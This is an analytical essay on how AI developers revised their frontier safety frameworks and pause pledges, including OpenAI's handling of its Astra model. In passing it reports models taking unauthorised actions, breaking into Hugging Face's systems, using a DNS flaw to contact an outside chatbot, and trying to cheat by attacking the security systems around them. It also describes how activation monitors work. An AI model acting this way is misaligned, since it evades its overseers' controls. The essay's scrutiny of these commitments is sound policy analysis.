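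That declaration came less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It bears out the company's claim that it would be more candid about thresholds once they stopped triggering drastic measures. But an underbidder would also make such a declaration, since admitting that a threshold has been reached is easy when little follows from it. The declaration could trigger the duty to delay if Anthropic were clearly ahead, but Amodei wrote that month that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

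Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of its work twice in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

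The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was closer to what version 1.0 had promised. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its methods for aligning the model. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before any frontier-advancing model can be used to help build more capable ones.

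These pauses weaken the claim that a company in Anthropic's position cannot stop alone, at least for pauses of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about a pause with no fixed end, such as one lasting until the company reached SL4. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the latest delay if it needs to. Version 1.0 would have required it to keep waiting until specified safeguards were in place, but it can now resume training whenever it judges that it has done enough.

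## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

OpenAI had also promised to stop work on a model that became too dangerous, and the promise was still in force when Astra reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company first announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached that threshold. It paused some of its work, added safeguards and said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. It released Astra 27 days after the first announcement.

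### The 2023 version

OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it would rate its models as low, medium, high or critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research alone. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

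If a model is rated critical for cyberattacks and new safeguards lower the rating to high, OpenAI can continue to develop the model but cannot release it. If the safeguards do not lower the rating, the company has to stop improving the model's abilities, although it can still work on making it safer.

This rule also applied to forecasts. In one of the beta's example scenarios, staff predict that a model in training will reach the "critical" risk level for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place, and outside auditors check the safeguards if the company can find qualified ones. OpenAI had imagined something close to the Astra case almost three years in advance. It also warned that its thresholds were speculative and said it would refine them.

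### What changed in April 2025

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | No release until safeguards bring the rating down to medium | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | No further development until safeguards bring the rating down to high | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, which it must also have in place during development |
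| Forecast to reach Critical | Same as for Critical | Extra safeguards during development |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions |
| Main dangers covered | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, plus access for researchers and governments | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

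The order to halt in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is worded more firmly than the beta's rule, but OpenAI never defined the Critical standard that would end the halt. The framework's examples of safeguards and security practices cover only models at the High level. OpenAI would therefore write the Critical standard after making the commitment and decide for itself whether it had met it.

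The change at the High level had a better justification. Under the beta, OpenAI would measure the benefit of its safeguards by repeating the same tests on the protected model. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions could score low on these tests even if a determined attacker could easily get round the refusals. Under version 2, OpenAI assesses each safeguard directly. But version 2 does not define how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently" small, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

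OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others. Under the beta, a model could reach the critical level for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to reach. A company that planned to break its promise would have had little reason to lower the threshold that triggers it.

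Other thresholds became harder to reach. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could help anyone make a known biological weapon, or if it could do AI research by itself. Version 2's Critical level for biology covers only models that can help create highly dangerous new threats or can carry out the whole production process. For AI research, it requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. A model that could steal its own weights was Critical under the beta, but version 2 does not require a halt for this ability alone.

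The competitor clause was new. It is narrower than Anthropic's was at the time, because OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its three main announcements about Astra before the release, although the clause would have given the company an excuse if it could have met the conditions.

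OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that society could not be left to deal with a model at the beta version's critical level for persuasion, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of dangers for further research, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information.

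OpenAI also weakened its promises of outside scrutiny. In the beta, it committed to independent audits of its test results, though it would decide how often. It also promised to keep giving researchers and governments access to its models. Version 2 has no general promise of such access. It makes outside testing of dangerous capabilities depend on OpenAI's judgement and on what is "available and feasible", although it still requires regular security checks by outside auditors.

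The changelog lists twelve changes, including a lower priority for safety drills. It omits the weaker audit commitment, the dropped promise of access, and the removal of the beta's rule that OpenAI would test a model whenever its effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements".

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to models that might act inside the company against their developers' wishes. But he thought the framework was not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

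In version 2, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. This was fair warning that the Critical rules were unfinished, but it also means that OpenAI expected to revise its most demanding promise before having to keep it. A reader who noticed the warning would have relied on the promise less, but the warning appears well after the table containing the requirement to halt.

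### The pledge of computing power

How much OpenAI would have to give up to follow the framework depended on what future models could do. By contrast, when OpenAI made its 2023 pledge, it could estimate how much computing power it was promising. It owed research on controlling highly capable AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and buying more later would not increase that amount.

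OpenAI created a Superalignment team to lead the work and dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

If that report is right, the amount OpenAI promised was fixed, so the company cannot easily blame an unforeseen rise in it. It may still have honestly underestimated how much its products would need the same chips, and so how hard it would be to give them up. The pledge also runs until July 2027, and a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 is probably a small part of what it has now, so the company could still deliver that quantity. But delivering it later would not make up for the time lost by researchers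 who needed the chips in 2024.

### Astra, from warning to release

| Date in 2026 | What version 2 required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical | Announced that Astra might be at Critical and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | The same | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and announced a rewrite |
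| 28 August | The same | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, and adequate protection during development | Placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Adequate safeguards and a public account of the test results | Released Astra with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities |

After several days of tests, OpenAI initially concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. The company tightened controls on the model's access to networks and tools and began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows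 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. A significant number of other tasks involving Astra were still on hold, and the company said its new security work had brought "great cost and delays".

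Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. This is not a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, and it is unrelated to the fifth the company pledged in 2023.

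By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra. It reported that experts had tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, and that Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. One attack let Astra run commands on a person's computer after they did nothing more than open a file in the browser. In a separate test built from 20 recent serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra also found and exploited two more flaws that nobody had reported.

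OpenAI had also strengthened its defences. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. These tests left out some of the protections users would face, so they do not measure how often attacks would succeed in practice.

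The results were encouraging, but OpenAI had no published number to compare them with. A refusal rate of 91.5% leaves about one jailbreak request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. Patience (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's safety documentation recorded a real decline in how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI relied partly on reading that reasoning to catch unauthorised actions.

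OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company planned to give a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities first, then extend access to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore accepted some inconvenience to its customers as well as delay.

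### How much of the promise OpenAI kept

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had stopped aspects of development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. The pause is better evidence of good faith than a published policy, because delays and extra computing power cost money. If the commitment had been only advertising, OpenAI could have tried to describe Astra as just below the threshold.

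But on 7 August OpenAI stopped only the Astra activities that did not meet its new security rules. Some training and testing continued under stricter controls, and the two-week pause covered only one kind of training. The company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it formally placed the current version at Critical.

Because of that order of events, the duty to halt may never have applied in full. OpenAI did not decide that Astra was at Critical until 1 September, when it also announced that its safeguards were sufficient. Version 2 allows this because it requires extra safeguards, not a complete stop, for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical. Under the beta's stricter forecast rule, OpenAI would have had to stop improving Astra's abilities by 7 August unless it already had safeguards that brought the risk down to high.

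Part of the pause may also have had little to do with the framework. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later wrote that it paused some training for two weeks afterward to make its research systems more secure. According to Fortune, the company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that the break-in had made the work more urgent. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have paused for Astra alone.

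The break-in probably also made it riskier to break the promise, because another accident soon afterwards would have looked much worse. If the risk were great enough, even a deliberate underbidder like Alder would keep its word. OpenAI's conduct therefore shows that it was willing to make a substantial sacrifice in August 2026, but not that it had intended to in 2023.

OpenAI also added some of its most important safeguards only after an accident, more than two years after promising to forecast such dangers. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This fits honest optimism, though OpenAI misjudged the model's abilities rather than the cost of safety.

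OpenAI had to stop work again within weeks of the release. On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. If staff classed the alert as a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI's August procedure allowed only 30 minutes. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

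This second stop makes it harder to argue that the August pause was only for show. But like the July incident, it came after a model had got past a barrier, and a threshold is supposed to make a developer act before that happens.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The beta assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to test models, forecast risks and send OpenAI's leaders a monthly report. Version 2 assigns duties to an internal advisory group, the company's leaders and a board committee, but does not commit OpenAI to keeping a separate team. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead its work on the framework.

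In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (covered in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). A spokesperson denied the report to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI said it still had the team, and that the people leading its work on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

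The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Constantin argued that no single team could now see all the risks together. A shared manager might solve that problem, or might not have enough time to. The reorganisation is weak evidence of underbidding. An underbidder would cut its preparations once it had received credit for them, but nobody appears to have lost a job, and OpenAI spent heavily on testing and protecting Astra in the weeks that followed.

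### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, while it was still deciding whether Astra was at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the levels it described. The timing is consistent with either a company trying to escape a promise as it fell due or one discovering which of its rules did not work. OpenAI had said sixteen months earlier that it would revise the framework before reaching Critical, so in one sense the rewrite was late.

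OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, and it released Astra under the old one. This is some evidence against the idea that the company was rewriting the rules so it could release Astra, because it did not need new rules to do so. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, but that document explains how the company meets legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

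OpenAI's later publications give some idea of what the new version may contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for such practices. Such a rule would apply earlier than the duty to halt at Critical, because OpenAI would have to make its case for every run, not only when a model seemed dangerous.

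OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop their output within 35 seconds. It will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence of safety falls short. These protections are substantial, but OpenAI itself decides how much evidence is enough.

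Outside scrutiny has also partly returned. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This gives the four organisations a closer view than the beta's general promise of access required. But OpenAI calls the arrangement a pilot, so it could end without any change to the framework.

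The new framework could be stronger than version 2 if OpenAI defines the Critical safeguards it left undefined in 2025, keeps the duty to halt when those safeguards are not in place, and makes outside checks permanent. Alternatively, OpenAI could follow Anthropic's February revision and replace the duty to halt with a duty to explain why it is going ahead.

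## Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

Google DeepMind never promised to stop work as firmly as Anthropic or OpenAI did. Under version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It therefore had less to renegotiate later, and its most important revisions concern how it decides that a model has become dangerous.

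Google built the framework around thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one, and a model that crosses the alert threshold needs a response plan. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to particular uses. Version 2.0 replaced this schedule with an intention to test "regularly". But it also recommended a security level for each threshold, which Google had previously left for later.

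| Version | Threshold for speeding up AI research | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Could speed up research significantly, "e.g. improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" | Google "would put on hold" its work or add protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | The response "may involve" a hold |
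| 3.0, September 2025 | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially "from historical rates" | No mention of a hold, but Google must judge the risk acceptable |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as in 3.0 | Same as in 3.0, with firmer conditions |

### How the AI research threshold lost its number

The AI research threshold covers models that speed up AI development. Google worries that such models could make AI harder for society to manage, and that a thief could use one to build something more dangerous. Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google has recommended the third of RAND's five security levels for models that cross this threshold.

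The fall from 3x to 2x between the first two versions did not necessarily make the threshold stricter. The 3x figure was for progress in algorithms, while the 2x figure was for AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. If algorithms and computing power each accounted for half of all progress, tripling the pace of progress in algorithms would double the total.

In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google removed the number, the dates and the word "can" from the threshold. Google announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict handling. Zhu cites the change as an example of a threshold losing its numerical benchmark.

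Suppose that AI progress ran at an average pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026, and that one company's models caused the increase. The pace has more than doubled since 2020–2024, so the models match the example in version 2.0. Under version 3.0, the company can choose which years count as history. If it chooses 2025, the pace has risen by only 40%, which it might not consider substantial. If it compared each year with the one before, and the pace kept rising by 40% a year, progress could become ten times as fast in seven years without crossing the threshold.

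Without the 2x example, outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had crossed the threshold, because the company would only have to say that the change was not substantial. With the example, a company that measured 2.1x and denied crossing the threshold would have to explain why its own example did not apply. It could still dispute the number, since Google offered 2x only as an example and there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI progress. In the earlier model, removing the number lowers *K*, the company's loss from breaking the promise, even if nobody removed it for that reason.

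Removing "can" also makes the threshold apply later. Under version 2.0, a model could cross it by being able to speed up progress, even if nobody had used it that way. Version 3.0 requires that somebody has used the model and that progress has already accelerated. By then, a thief would have had reason to steal the model. The alert threshold is supposed to warn Google in time, but Google decides where to set it.

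Google may have thought 2x implied more precision than anyone could achieve. But Anthropic and OpenAI put numbers on their versions of this threshold, so Google could have kept one too.

The timing gives little reason to think Google was avoiding an obligation it would soon have had to meet. More than a year later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the research were becoming automated. If that is right, Google removed the number well before it would have had to act on it. But the finding is hard to check, because the framework no longer indicates, even roughly, how much acceleration would count.

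### What else changed in version 3.0

Google made other thresholds vaguer too. The one for major cyberattacks had required a model to cut attackers' costs at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. The new one requires a model to help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google also dropped a threshold for models that could make attacks on poorly defended organisations much cheaper.

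Under version 3.0, Google can also consider rivals' weak safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. It reasons that if a similar model with few protections is already public, another adds little risk. This may be true of a single release, but if two companies both reason this way, each can use the other's model to justify its own, and safeguards may fall to the level of whichever company has the weaker ones. Google did not adopt the conditions in OpenAI's competitor clause, such as keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

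Such comparisons were only partly new in version 3.0, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats them as new. In version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google could already accept lower security for a model no more capable than others that were widely available, provided that those had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.0, the other models only need to have weaker security. Rivals' conduct therefore has more influence on individual releases, although Google deleted a general warning that it might not adopt the framework's protocols if other companies did not adopt similar ones.

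Version 2.0 named three councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that might approve Google's response to an alert, so outsiders at least knew whom to ask. Version 3.0 assigns the review of safety cases to an "appropriate governance function". In August 2026, Darth Sahara reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) that Google was moving 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from Google DeepMind to the division responsible for public policy and government relations. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether this changed who approves a release.

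Google also weakened its commitment to updating its safety cases. In version 2.0, it wrote that it would update them through red-teaming and new threat analysis. In version 3.0, it wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. If testers found a way past the safeguards a month after release, Google could now decide that its original safety case was still good enough.

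Version 3.0 also strengthened some commitments. Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and promised to update the framework at least once a year. It extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that had crossed an AI research threshold. This closed a gap, because a company can use such a model to build more powerful ones without releasing it.

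By Zhu's count, Google weakened or removed 17 commitments in version 3.0, strengthened 7 and added 8. Flynn and colleagues' announcement described the manipulation threshold and the reviews of internal use, but not the comparisons with rivals, the missing councils or the weaker wording on safety cases. An underbidder would have reason to describe the revision this way, but so would a company that was proud of its new measures.

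### What version 3.1 strengthened

Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) went against this trend. Zhu counts 10 commitments strengthened, 11 added and 6 weakened or removed. He traced twelve revisions by various companies, and version 3.1 was one of only three that did not consist mostly of weakenings, excluding new commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September.

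Google raised its recommended security for models that cross the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers. Google's added measures cost money, so its change is some evidence that developers don't revise frameworks only to cut costs.

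Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other covers models that can work out their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. In version 3.0, Google had described its approach to that danger as "illustrative only". It now promises to assess the risk periodically and to add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

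The new threshold is firmer than its counterpart in version 3.0 but sits in a less serious category. In that version, Google had listed nearly the same ability as a Critical level, though only as an illustration. Google also removed a higher level for models that could undermine control even while people monitored their reasoning. It had research under way for that level but had never had a safeguard.

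A smaller edit made the framework firmer. In version 3.0, Google would accept the risk from a dangerous model "if, for example," it met certain conditions. Version 3.1 removes "for example", so the conditions are no longer just illustrations. Google can still meet the security condition by judging its existing protection adequate.

Version 3.1 also includes a changelog and a glossary. Its governance section is only three sentences long and names no council. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but criticised the thin governance section and the continued reliance on Google's own judgement. Google did not restore a number to the AI research threshold. It also promised only to review the framework each year, whereas it had previously promised to update it.

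### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this appeared to break Google's 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would have been hard to argue that the model was not powerful enough for the promise to apply.

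The first model card appeared almost a month after the model became publicly available, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. On 28 April, Google updated the card to mention outside testers, but did not name them.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's head, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (2025). In the letter, published by PauseAI (2025), they accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They relied mainly on the Seoul commitments, under which companies must be open about their testing and disclose how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved. The signatories called the first model card "minimal" and complained that Google would not tell journalists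 whether government agencies had tested the model. They asked Google to set a specific timeline for publishing future reports.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But the company confirmed to TIME that it had not given the institute access before the release.

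The complaint about disclosure is stronger than any complaint about the lack of government testing. The Seoul text calls for outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so Google did not necessarily have to involve the institute before release. But it did have to disclose what role governments played, and it could have done so in one sentence, even if they had played none. Unlike a pause, this would have been easy, so an honest mistake about how hard it would be is a poor explanation for the delay.

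### Changing a promise by redefining a word

In April, a Google product director told TechCrunch that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet have a model card because Google had labelled it "experimental". On that view, Google had no duty to publish a model card until it considered the model finished, even if the public could already use it.

Suppose Larch, the developer in the earlier example, promises a safety report with every release. Larch opens a new model to anyone with an account but calls it an experiment. Six weeks later, it drops the label and publishes the report. The public could use and misuse the same model from the start, but Larch can say it kept its promise. Zhu's method of comparing successive texts would show no change, because the wording of the promise stayed the same.

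There are good reasons to treat real experiments differently: a developer can learn about a model's flaws by letting a few people use it, and a small group can do less damage. On 30 September 2026 Google initially gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) appeared on Google's blog two weeks later. Because access was restricted, it is reasonable not to count the September launch as a public release. The argument is much weaker for a model that is labelled experimental but open to everyone.

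Google's framework once had a similar gap. Version 2.0 required approval of a safety case before "general availability deployment", which Google defined as public use "intended for production" without significant restrictions. An experimental model could fall outside that definition even if anyone could use it. Version 3.0 required approval before any external deployment, and version 3.1's glossary confirms that this includes small private releases. However, Google may now skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. These rules concern internal review, so they would not have made Google publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card sooner.

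A dispute in February 2026 concerned when an updated model needs a new assessment. Version 3.0 required Google to reassess a model that had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that on 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

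When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this model all along. If so, Google had publicly relied on evaluations of the wrong model. It may still have met its duty to reassess, since the framework did not require it to publish the results.

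Two months later, version 3.1 made a new assessment less likely. An increase in a model's performance, however large, now requires one only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Version 3.0 had given this concern as the purpose of reassessment but had not made it a condition.

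## xAI's and Meta's frameworks

Google explained the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental. xAI made a similar argument in August 2025, when it released a coding model that exceeded the company's new limit on dishonesty and said the limit did not apply to coding models. xAI dropped the limit in June 2026 without giving a reason. Meta also relaxed an important rule in 2026, but listed the change in its new framework.

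### xAI's drafts and revisions

On 10 February, the day of the Seoul deadline, xAI (2025) published a draft of its Risk Management Framework and said it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by about 10 May. It released the update on 20 August.

The draft bound xAI to little in the meantime, because it applied only to "future models not currently in development". According to a list that xAI (2025) published in December, the company began training Grok 4 and its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, around September 2024, so the draft covered neither. The only listed model that xAI started after February was Grok 4.1, and by the time xAI released it, the August framework had replaced the draft.

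All the draft's numerical limits were placeholders. xAI wrote eleven of them as letters with examples, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. Some of the examples would have been hard to meet. On the virology test, the best models of the time scored 35.4%, and expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities.

When xAI (2025) published the full framework in August, it kept only one of the eleven limits, the one on lying. It added a limit under which a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This swap was defensible because a model that knows a lot of virology can still be safe if it refuses to share the dangerous parts.

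| Version | Limit on lying | Outside testing of safeguards | Changes, by Zhu's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 February 2025 | A placeholder, with 50% as an example | Promised | |
| Second draft, 20 February 2025 | Same | Promised | 1 weaker |
| 20 August 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 | No promise | 17 weaker, 10 stronger, 7 new |
| 30 December 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 | No promise | 1 weaker, 3 stronger, 5 new |
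| 30 June 2026 | None | No promise | 24 weaker, 10 stronger, 10 new |

Zhu, who counts removed commitments as weakened, found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI for any of the four revisions. In its drafts, xAI promised to publish "any material changes" to its tests and thresholds "within a reasonable period", but it left that promise out of the August version. Posting a new file arguably makes the changes public, but readers have to find them by comparing the two texts.

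xAI (2025) made one substantive change in its second draft, and it is easy to miss. The change allowed Grok to answer a dangerous request if the information was "readily and easily available", for instance through an internet search. This is sensible for a fact in any textbook, but a model can also combine scattered public facts into a usable plan, a danger that xAI itself described in August.

xAI also softened its commitment on emergencies in the August version. In the drafts, it said it would "immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. Its language on security became firmer, however, because it had previously said it intended to protect its models against theft by criminals and now said the protections were in place.

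### Outside testing of safeguards

In both drafts, xAI said it would have "both internal and qualified external red teams" try to get past Grok's safeguards. In August it wrote instead that it would "continually evaluate and improve robustness to adversarial attacks", without saying who would do the testing. In the August version, xAI still mentions external red teams, but only to say that it may show them unredacted documents.

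A company's own staff may test its safeguards less harshly than outsiders would, especially if a release depends on the result. In the earlier example, Larch's outside specialists got past its filter in three days. Under xAI's August wording, a developer could skip outside testing without breaking its promise.

xAI did not stop working with outsiders. It reported in August that independent assessors had tested its models' hacking abilities, and it had chosen which biological and chemical topics to block with help from organisations including SecureBio and RAND. But testing what a model can do is different from testing whether its safeguards hold.

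The cost of hiring testers is fairly easy to predict, so honest optimism is a poor explanation for this change. xAI's best defence is that it clearly marked the earlier documents as drafts, so readers had less reason to rely on them.

### The limit on lying

The surviving limit used a test called MASK, which checks whether a model says what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. Suppose a tester asks a model to write an advertisement for a medicine and tells it that mentioning side effects will hurt sales, and the model writes that there are none. If the tester then asks neutrally about side effects and the model answers that the medicine causes headaches, the model lied in the advertisement.

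xAI's August framework required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be "less than 1 out of 2" for deployment, so a model could lie on almost half the questions and still meet the requirement.

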